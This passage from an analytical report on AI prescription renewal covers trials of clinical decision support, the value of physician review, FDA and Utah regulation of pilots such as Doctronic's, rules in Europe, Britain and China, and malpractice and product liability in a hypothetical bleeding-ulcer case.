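In a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

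The diagnoses and treatment plans in the trial's records were also better, yet there was no clear benefit to patients. This may be because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks even if their treatment is imperfect. If raters find treatment errors in half of all visits but treatment fails within two weeks in only 2%, most of those errors can't be causing failures in that time. Fewer errors in the records are therefore weak evidence of less harm to patients.

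Many officers did not act on the warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. About 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so officers were sometimes right to ignore a warning, but that explains only a small part of their failure to act.

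Penda had seen the same problem in the earlier study. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among officers who could not see the alerts. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Early versions also produced too many alerts, and people learn to click past alerts when there are too many. Penda made the alerts more selective, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, and the clear reduction in treatment errors came only after this work began. A company that only gives a busy physician an "approve" button has no reason to expect a similar result.

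In one case, a clinician using software caught a heart defect that either might have missed alone. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, used a stethoscope and heard a whooshing sound from an infant's heart. Software that only read text could not have heard it. But Njeri credited the tool with preventing a missed diagnosis, saying that on any other day the child would have gone home with the defect undetected. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

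### Removing the check or keeping it

The argument for removing a weak check is that it takes time and gives false reassurance. In Goh's study, physicians added no measurable benefit to GPT-4, and AMIE's reviewers made more diagnoses worse than better. A patient may run out of tablets while waiting for approval. People who hear that a doctor approves every renewal may assume that someone has looked for problems the software missed. The doctor may also take the blame for a decision they had half a minute to judge.

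This argument is persuasive for easy, repetitive decisions in which the reviewer reads only what the software wrote, because even a more careful reviewer can't see a potassium result that is missing from that text.

The opposing argument is that average scores, like agreement rates, count a grave error the same as a trivial one, so the arrangement with the lower score can be safer. The sepsis study supports this argument, because the system did worst in unusual cases and the overall result did not show it. MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient is an older example of an error that any physician would catch.

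However, a clinician's ability to catch such errors depends on the information they have. Njeri had a stethoscope, and the supervisors in Boston could talk to the patient. A physician who approves renewals for a company may have only the software's transcript. The good record of doctors at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that this physician would catch errors too.

### Evidence that would decide between them

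For a given task, the choice depends mainly on how often the system is wrong, how often reviewers fix its errors, and how often they spoil its sound decisions. Review reduces harm if:

e × c × K > (1 − e) × s

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors reviewers correct, and s is the share of sound decisions they spoil. K is how many times worse it is to let an error through than to spoil a sound decision.

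The dermatology study gives all the numbers except K. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of them, so c is 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA had right, so s is about 10%. The physicians therefore prevented 31 mistakes and added 67. Review would still be worthwhile if the mistakes they prevented were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the ones they added.

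Suppose that 10 in 1,000 renewal requests are dangerous, and that physicians catch six of them but needlessly delay 6% of the other 990, or about 59. Review is then worthwhile if a dangerous renewal is more than about ten times as bad as a needless delay. As with the threshold for escalation, whether review is worthwhile can differ between apixaban and loratadine even if the software is equally accurate with both.

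Researchers could measure c and s by giving the same renewals, some with planted errors, to the software, to physicians working alone and to physicians reviewing the software's decisions. The reviewers should work at their normal pace and see only the records they would have in practice. A second group of reviewers with full patient charts would show whether reviewers miss errors because they are inattentive or because they lack information.

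The planted errors should also be rare enough that reviewers don't come to expect them. If 1 renewal in 200 has a planted error, testing 100 errors takes 20,000 reviews, or about 333 hours at a minute each. At 1 in 50, it takes 83 hours, which one health system could manage. But reviewers would probably be more alert than in ordinary work, so the result would overstate how many errors they usually catch.

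Trials that measure patient outcomes are harder. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), results that matter more to patients, such as deaths, are harder to attribute to the model because they have many other causes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 primary care patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Google is running a nationwide randomized study of AI in virtual care with Included Health, a US provider, which may provide evidence on common outcomes.

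A trial can be much smaller if serious harm is fairly common with the drug it studies. If 2% of patients on a blood thinner have a serious bleed within a year when physicians check each renewal, a trial with about 3,800 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% without the check.

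## Who can permit a machine to prescribe

Even if a trial showed that renewals were safe without a clinician's check, a company would still need legal permission to drop the check. In the United States, both the FDA and the states could claim the power to give that permission. The FDA decides which medical devices may be sold, and the states decide who may practise medicine. An insulin pump is plainly a device, and it delivers a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Software that questions a patient and issues the prescription resembles both a device and a practitioner.

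A device maker has to show that one product works for a stated purpose, while a doctor shows general competence through training and exams and may then treat almost any condition unless a state board intervenes. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, and each state decides who that is. Software that acts alone therefore probably needs both FDA clearance and a state licence, because neither would satisfy the other requirement.

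According to AP, Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. But Daniel Aaron, a Utah physician and legal scholar, argues in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* that the software meets the federal definition of a device and that neither federal nor state safeguards are protecting patients.

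### The exemption for decision support

The federal definition of a device covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, sets out the first condition, and *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, quotes the fourth. The last two columns apply the four conditions to Utah's pilots once physicians no longer approve each prescription.

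| Condition for the exemption | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment | Probably met, since a photograph of a label is not a medical image | Probably not met, since it scores acne from photographs |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient data or guidelines | Probably met | Probably met apart from the photographs |
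| It supports or advises a health care professional | Not met | Not met |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it | Not met | Not met |

The last two conditions assume that the software's output goes to a professional before it affects the patient. If Doctronic's software sends a lisinopril renewal straight to the pharmacy, no professional receives a recommendation or can examine the reasons for it before the decision takes effect. Reviewing the renewal afterward is too late to meet either condition.

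Doctronic has a better argument for the exemption while physicians still approve every renewal, because the software recommends and a physician decides, much as with MYCIN. But the software also questions patients directly, and the exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to do. Doctronic's agreement with Utah describes a path to renewals without prior approval, so a change in the review schedule could alter the software's federal status even if its code stayed the same.

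Software that falls outside the exemption is a device only if it also meets the basic definition. A program that only forwarded refill requests to a clinic might not meet it. Doctronic's software asks about side effects and assesses whether treatment should continue, so it would be hard to describe as clerical.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026, the day Utah announced the Doctronic pilot. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that the agency was adding conditions that Congress never wrote, Covington reports. The new version is more lenient towards software that advises doctors. For example, when only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA will generally not enforce device rules against a program merely because it offers a single recommendation. The change does little for Doctronic, because exempt software must still advise a professional. Software that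 supports decisions by patients and caregivers generally still counts as a device, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training.

Eric Bressman (2026) also argues, in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, that the pilot's software meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance. This is the most natural reading of the exemption, but neither a court nor the FDA has publicly applied it to Doctronic.

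### The FDA's latest position

When the AP asked about AI prescribing in July 2026, an FDA spokesperson replied that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Bressman wrote in April that the company said it had not communicated with the agency.

By September, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. It is not obvious which devices count as generative. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, points to Updoc, one of the companies building agents for ADVOCATE. In December 2025, the FDA cleared an Updoc product that combines a language model with fixed rules, for use under a clinician's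 supervision. That clearance shows that a conversational product can get FDA clearance, but not that the agency would accept a model that decides on treatment without a clinician.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output would cause. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA gives prescribing medication as an example of fully autonomous action. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even though the software would act alone in both cases. By the same logic, Nolla should face lighter requirements for acne creams than Doctronic does for blood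 thinners.

The FDA is also considering an assessment modelled on the training and testing of doctors. Testers can check a conventional program on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but a conversation with a patient can go in too many directions for that. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a report for regulatory professionals, the FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product as patients would use it, since a service can be badly designed even if its language model is good.

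The first part of the assessment would be a set of benchmarks. According to Innolitics, these would cover matters such as recognizing emergencies, staying within the permitted task, asking follow-up questions and calculating doses for patients with weak kidneys. Needless escalation would count as a fault too. The second part would confirm performance in more realistic conditions, with five methods of increasing rigour:

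1. Running the software on past patients' data.
2. Running it silently alongside normal care.
3. Having it interview actors who play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Testing it in a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

Not every product would need all five. The FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Accepting more uncertainty may be unavoidable for rare errors, but it is a bad trade if the monitoring relies mainly on patients' complaints.

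The main question for Utah is which generative AI functions count as devices. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not settle this, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency says on its web page for the paper that it is not proposing any policy, and that the paper does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

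Patients, providers and companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on October 19, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has described the goal as formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That could take some time. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later.

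The FDA also has a testing programme, called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the programme collect data from real patients without first obtaining the usual authorization, and one provides therapy through an AI voice agent. TEMPO is the nearest federal equivalent to Utah's sandbox, and a prescribing company that wanted federal permission could reasonably ask for a similar arrangement.

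The FDA's inaction on Utah is not permission. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore, notes that the agency has sometimes deferred to states that authorize an activity. The FDA could do so again, or a new commissioner could decide that Doctronic has been marketing an unauthorized device.

### What Utah waived

In Schedule A of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules as long as the company keeps to the agreement's terms. Utah did not give Doctronic's software a medical licence. The promise covers the law against practising without a licence, but only for renewals that follow the company's proposal, and it does not protect Doctronic's other services.

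Schedule A also relaxes the rules for telehealth. Utah normally expects a telehealth provider to take a history, follow standards of practice and be able to refer patients elsewhere. The state treats Doctronic's software as meeting several of these duties if it asks the agreed questions and follows the agreed escalation steps. Unlike a human telehealth provider, the software does not have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient's next doctor may therefore learn of a renewal only from the patient or the pharmacy.

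A separate waiver protects the named prescriber, the licensed clinician whose name appears on a prescription even if software made the decision. The division will not discipline this clinician for unprofessional conduct or for helping unlicensed practice if the clinician serves only as the named prescriber for the renewal and does not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider.

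The second condition has the odd effect of giving physicians more legal protection if they don't interact with the patient. Suppose a physician whose name is on an apixaban renewal sees a worrying answer in the transcript and phones the patient. The physician has then interacted with the patient and can no longer rely on this waiver. The rule has a good reason behind it, since a doctor who talks to a patient should meet a doctor's ordinary standards, but it protects a physician who ignores the worrying answer more than one who calls.

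The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients on its Q&A page that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". This seems to conflict with Schedule A, which suspends enforcement of several of those standards for named prescribers. The office may mean that the standards still exist and still apply to everything else the clinician does, but a patient would probably understand the assurance more broadly.

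The office also says that a licensed physician approves every refill, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the software. This wording helps meet the federal requirement for a licensed practitioner, because it treats the physician as the person who issues the order. But if the physician does issue the order, the software is closer to a tool than a practitioner, and the FDA regulates tools for treating patients. If the software issues it instead, the pharmacy has a prescription from something that no state has licensed.

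Utah cannot waive federal law, and its agreement with Doctronic requires the company to obtain any federal permissions it needs and show them to the state on request. The office also cannot rewrite Utah's rules or grant waivers alone, because the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. These limits keep the experiment small, but they leave it to Doctronic, which has the most to lose, to ask about FDA authorization.

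The permission is also limited to renewals for Utah residents that are sent to pharmacists licensed in Utah. Most states' pharmacy and medical laws are written on the assumption that a licensed human issues each prescription, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. A Utah patient who runs out of tablets on holiday in Colorado cannot count on a pharmacist there to accept the software's renewal.

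### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board was not part of the decision. The state and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service began in December, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. The state announced it on January 6. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told AP that members learned of the pilot from the news. Doctronic's proposal had listed, as one advantage of the pilot, that the board could learn from it.

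Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, attended the board's meeting in March. Several members told him that renewing drugs without seeing the patient amounted to practising medicine without a licence. When they asked whether physicians could opt out, Boyd said they could not, because the service deals directly with consumers and the choice belongs to the patient. A doctor who wants to see a patient before continuing a drug can therefore stop the software from renewing it only by limiting or cancelling the prescription in a way the software can detect.

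In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that without one, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting them, and accused it of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients.

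The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their changes, and it denied any financial interest in the outcome. The department described the board as advisory and invited its members to review data, assess future proposals and recommend specialists. It also told KUER that the law had not required it to consult the board.

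In a footnote to its reply, the department argued that under Utah's open meetings law, the board should produce such letters only in public meetings. This procedural objection may be correct, but it doesn't address whether it is safe to renew blood thinners this way.

The state had the better argument on immediate suspension, because prior review protected patients from the software's obvious mistakes. But the board was mostly worried about what would happen after that review ended, and the state's reply included little about that beyond the phrase "consistent safety". KUER also noted that the state had not disclosed the outside reviewers' overall conclusions. The state could easily have shown its own board the plan during the ten weeks between signing and announcing the agreement.

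The dispute led the board to set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with Boyd's office, and companies now have to revise their proposals in response to its feedback. The dispute also led the office to amend Doctronic's agreement so that the 250-prescription requirement applies to each group of drugs separately.

According to HealthDay, Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and as a result a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. Boyd told KSL that board members had been included in developing the pilot. The pilot's terms are stricter than Doctronic's in some ways. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the service must return to full prior review after a severe adverse event. The stricter terms may be due to the board's involvement, but they could equally be due to Nolla's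 software making first prescriptions.

The board still has no veto. The AI office and the licensing division sign the agreements and could approve a pilot over the working group's objections. Giving the board a binding vote would bring in more clinical knowledge, but it would also let a profession block a competitor. A reasonable compromise would be to require the state to publish the board's advice and answer it in writing before a pilot begins.

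### Bills and licensing proposals

A waiver suits an experiment that ends after a year or two, but a permanent service needs a law that allows software to prescribe. The main proposals for such a law differ in who would give permission and how much evidence they would require.

| Route | Who would give permission | What the software would have to satisfy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (federal) | A state and the FDA | State authorization and the FDA's device rules | Still in committee in April 2026 |
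| Idaho House Bill 945 and Iowa HSB 766 | The state | Licensing rules, including audits | Proposed in 2026, with no passage reported |
| Bressman's licensing framework | A licensing system with a central authority | Competency tests, then continuing surveillance | A published proposal, not a bill |
| The FDA's competency assessment | The FDA | Benchmarks, clinical confirmation and monitoring | A discussion paper, with comments closed |

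The federal bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs. It requires both state approval and FDA approval, clearance or authorization of the technology, though commentators often mention only the state requirement. The bill would settle whether software can count as a practitioner, but it would not help Doctronic avoid the FDA. Bressman argues that the bill's existence suggests the law is at least unsettled without it, though people also propose bills to confirm what they believe the law already allows. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

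The same deadline applies to the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy (2026), it would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. Language models would be replaced several times in ten years, so the conditions for renewing a waiver would matter more than the first approval.

PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that bills in Idaho and Iowa would create licences for AI systems that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision. Iowa bills with the prefix HSB are study bills, which are still in committee. Neither state carries unfinished bills from 2026 into 2027, so any that failed this year must be reintroduced. AP reports that many state bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI. A state licence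 would give the software firmer legal standing than Utah's promise not to enforce the law, but it could not remove the FDA's authority over medical devices.

Texas and Wyoming are copying Utah's approach instead and waiving rules for AI, according to AP. Sharif Vakili, Updoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies will face a patchwork of state rules or an overreaction after bad actors cause harm.

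Bressman wants software to earn permission more the way doctors do. A system would have to demonstrate defined competencies before treating patients, and regulators would keep monitoring it afterwards. Board-style exams would not be enough, because language models can pass them and still invent facts, agree with a mistaken patient or give inconsistent answers. Bressman compares the current situation to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed wide differences between medical schools and led to common standards. States still license doctors, but national bodies set most of the requirements.

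Medical licensing relies on the doctor who treats a patient being the same person who passed the exam, even ten years later. A company can replace its language model overnight, and one faulty version can treat thousands of people at once. A licence for software would therefore have to name the version, require new tests after major changes and allow a regulator to suspend every copy immediately. Bressman's call for continuing surveillance is consistent with this, but surveillance needs a body with the money and authority to do it, and Bressman doubts that the FDA intends to take it on.

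In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah lists a licensing model in which the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline the software afterwards. This is one of several ideas that the state wants the board to assess. It is attractive because each authority would do work it already knows how to do, but it depends on an FDA evaluation that does not yet exist for such software.

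The American Medical Association opposes letting software practise medicine alone. According to AP, it responded to Utah's first pilot by warning that prescription renewals are not "routine checkboxes". John Whyte, its chief executive, argues that AI tools that practise alone must meet standards as high as those for humans, and doubts that they can. Smith objects that Doctronic's formulary includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer between renewals.

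Adam Meier, the Cicero Institute's director for health policy, replies that the resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors have income at stake, and so do the companies that want to replace some of their work, but these motives don't change the medical risks, such as an ulcer in a patient taking apixaban. A blinded comparison with ordinary refill clinics could test Smith's objection. Whyte's standard is fair, but Whyte's prediction that software cannot meet it goes beyond the evidence, particularly for a narrow task like prescribing acne cream.

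### Europe, Britain and China

EU law also regulates devices separately from practitioners, but it has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that renews prescriptions for blood thinners could easily be class III. An independent organization called a notified body must assess products in all three classes before they go on sale.

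This approval would cover only the device. EU law defines a prescription as something issued by a qualified professional, and each member state decides which professions qualify. A company with a certified product would still need either a doctor to issue the prescription or a change in the law.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, but the oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. Reviewing a sample of prescriptions might therefore be enough for acne cream, but it would be hard to defend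 for a drug that could kill a patient before anyone reviewed the prescription.

The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for this duty in medical devices. The postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves it to August 2, 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, so the oversight duty may apply to them in a weaker form.

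Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, but a company that uses health data for such a decision generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient must also be able to contest the result and have a human intervene. A patient in Lyon could agree to let software decide whether to renew a prescription, and then demand that a person reconsider a refusal.

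A token human check may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a doctor approves nearly every prescription renewal within seconds, the software might legally be the one making the decision.

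The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the professionals who may prescribe in the UK, including doctors, dentists and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists. Software is not among them. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has proposed moving more medical software into higher risk classes, which would require outside assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies and regulators work out how to test difficult products. Unlike Utah's sandbox, the Airlock does not suspend the rules on who may prescribe. In September 2025 the MHRA announced a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's general limits on automated decisions but kept tighter limits on decisions that rely on health data.

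China has the clearest ban on automated prescribing. In 2022, its National Health Commission issued trial rules for online medical care that forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The doctor who sees the patient must personally issue the prescription, and AI software may not replace the doctor during the consultation. Rules from 2018 had already limited online care to follow-up visits for common and chronic diseases, so the ban covers much the same cases that Utah chose as the safest to start with. The wording is less clear about prescriptions that software drafts and a doctor then checks and signs, because the doctor issues the prescription but the software wrote it.

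## Who answers when a patient is harmed

Under China's rules, a doctor must personally issue each prescription, so it is fairly clear who answers for a bad one. Utah's pilots are heading for a stage where no doctor considers individual renewals. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, has asked who would be liable if such a refill harmed a patient, according to Reason.

A patient harmed by an ordinary refill can turn to one named clinician, whose licence can be revoked and whose insurer can pay. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their August 2026 article, Jaiswal and colleagues argue that automated renewal spreads responsibility across five parties: the company that built the software, a contracted physician who checked only earlier requests, the state office that permitted the pilot, the pharmacy that filled the order, and the patient, who accepted the company's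 terms.

### Four kinds of accountability

Answering for harm can mean explaining the decision, paying compensation, facing professional discipline or correcting the system. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company can compensate a patient in full without fixing the fault in its software.

| | Ordinary refill | Doctronic renewal without prior review |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | The doctor, from memory and the patient's chart | The company, from its software's log |
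| Paying compensation | The doctor's or clinic's insurer | Probably the company's insurer, though courts have not settled this |
| Facing discipline | The doctor, before the licensing board | Possibly nobody, since software has no licence and the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor who is merely the named prescriber |
| Correcting the system | The doctor or clinic, for its own patients | The company, for every patient at once |

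Automation does best at correction, because one change to the software can protect everybody who uses it. It does worst at discipline.

### The case of the bleeding ulcer

Suppose a 68-year-old in Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent strokes, and renewed it through Doctronic three months ago. Since then the patient has started taking ibuprofen for a bad knee and developed a stomach ulcer, which is bleeding slowly. A blood test at a clinic last week showed anaemia, but nobody has told the patient. During the next renewal, the patient mentions the ibuprofen and says that their stools have been dark. The software renews the apixaban for 90 days. The pilot has reached its last phase, so no physician reviews the renewal first, and the pharmacist fills it. Nine days later the ulcer bleeds heavily. The patient survives but has $300,000 in medical bills and lost earnings.

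### Malpractice

To win a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that a clinician owed them a duty of care, that the care fell below the professional standard, that this caused the injury, and that the injury led to losses.

The standard of care is the easiest part to establish. If a patient taking apixaban and ibuprofen reported dark stools, a careful clinician would suspect internal bleeding and have the patient examined that day.

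Causation is harder, because ulcers also bleed in people who take no blood thinner. If a drug multiplies the risk of a bleed by R, the share of bleeds among its users that would not have happened without it is:

(R − 1) ÷ R

If apixaban doubled this patient's risk of haemorrhage, it would account for half of that risk, just short of the usual test that the drug was more likely than not to blame. If it tripled the risk, it would account for two thirds, which would meet the test. The patient has a better argument. A referral would have led doctors to find and treat the ulcer, which would probably have prevented the haemorrhage whatever the drug contributed.

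The biggest legal problem is deciding who owed the patient a duty of care. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be negligent. Its maker can be, but a court would have to decide whether to compare the company with a careful physician or a careful software company. The choice matters because a careful software company might have tested 10,000 conversations and still missed the fault that led the system to renew a drug that a careful physician would not have renewed.

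The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy favours the comparison with a physician. In its May memorandum, it described Doctronic as in effect "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". A court does not have to agree, but the regulator's opinion would help the patient. It might also reduce the patient's compensation. If Doctronic counts as a health care provider, Utah's malpractice statute applies, which generally limits compensation for pain and suffering to $450,000.

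Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody had brought a claim that raised the question. She also saw little sign that such claims were coming.

### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the patient must prove that the software is a product, that it was defective when the company supplied it, and that the defect caused the injury. In principle, the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

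In practice, carelessness still partly matters, because the patient would allege a defect in the design, and many US courts then ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. That is easy to show here, since the bleeding questions that the state's own AI office proposed in May 2026 would have sent this patient to a physician. If Doctronic had not adopted the proposal, the patient could cite it as proof that a safer design was feasible. If Doctronic had adopted it and the software renewed the drug anyway, the patient could argue that the product did not work as designed.

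It is less certain whether software is a product. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one when it fails to produce the result its makers designed it to produce. A renewal program fits that description better than an encyclopedia does, because it acts on its conclusion.

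Three federal rulings from 2025 bear on the question, although none of them concerned a prescription.

- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.
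- In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients alleged that an insurer had used an algorithm to cut off nursing care. A Minnesota judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue, because the insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff would make the decisions.
- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California judge let a group of job applicants pursue a discrimination claim together against the maker of screening software. The same judge had held in 2024 that a software maker can be an employer's agent if the employer hands the screening over to its program.

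*Garcia* is the most useful case for the patient, whose complaint is about a missing safeguard and not about anything the software expressed. *Lokken* suggests a further claim, that the patient did not get what the company had promised. Doctronic's terms call its Utah service "physician-authorized", while Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a page for patients, explains that no physician needs to approve each renewal. A patient who relied on the terms could make this claim, and the company would cite the page in its defence.

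Doctronic's lack of FDA authorization may also make it easier to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest device review, blocks most state-law claims that an approved device was badly designed. Implanted defibrillators go through that review, so a person injured by a badly designed one may have no claim against its maker. Makers of software that the FDA has never reviewed don't have this protection.

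### The prescriber, the pharmacist and the state

Every prescription in the pilots goes out under a physician's licence, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each order. The patient would argue that anyone who puts their name on a prescription accepts responsibility for it. The physician would reply that they never saw the patient's conversation with the system, and that the state had approved this arrangement. If one physician's name were on 10,000 renewals a year, reading them all at five minutes each would take 833 hours.

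The patient has a stronger claim over the physician's own actions, such as approving a protocol that fails to screen out patients with dark stools. The state's waiver does not protect the physician in a civil case, because it only stops the licensing division from taking action.

The claim against the pharmacist is weak in this case because the pharmacy had no record of the ibuprofen, which the patient bought off the shelf. If the same pharmacy had dispensed a similar painkiller on a doctor's prescription, the pharmacist should have noticed the clash. Utah's courts generally let pharmacists rely on the prescriber to warn patients about a drug's risks, but in 2008 the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a pharmacy that had dispensed a weight-loss drug after it was withdrawn from the market. Pharmacists can rely on the prescriber because the prescriber knows the patient. That reason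 is much weaker if no prescriber has considered the patient, so a court might expect more of pharmacists who fill renewals labelled as AI-generated.

A claim against the state would almost certainly fail, because Utah law keeps the government immune from claims over its decisions to grant permits, licences and similar authorizations. Doctronic has agreed to cover any losses that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing division suffer from Doctronic's work under the agreement. This protects taxpayers, but it gives the patient no extra right to compensation, and it is worth nothing if the company runs out of money.

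Jaiswal's five parties do not include the clinic that failed to pass on the anaemia result. The patient may have a good claim against it, and Doctronic's lawyers would certainly point that out.

### If the patient left out a symptom

Utah juries divide fault among everyone who contributed to an injury, including the patient. Each defendant pays only its own share. A patient who bears half the fault or more gets nothing. The percentages below are invented, but the payments follow from Utah's rule.

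| | Patient mentioned the dark stools | Software asked only about "side effects", and the patient didn't mention them | Software asked directly, and the patient denied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 60% ($180,000) | 45% ($135,000) | 15% |
| Clinic | 25% ($75,000) | 25% ($75,000) | 25% |
| Named prescriber | 10% ($30,000) | 5% ($15,000) | 5% |
| Pharmacist | 5% ($15,000) | 5% ($15,000) | 5% |
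| Patient | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Patient receives | $300,000 | $240,000 | Nothing |

The wording of the question therefore affects who pays. A patient can hardly be at fault for not knowing that dark stools are a side effect of a blood thinner. Asking "Have your stools been black or like tar?" gives the patient a fair chance to answer, and gives Doctronic a good defence if the answer is false. Detailed questions about bleeding would make patients safer and protect the company, so it has little reason to resist them.

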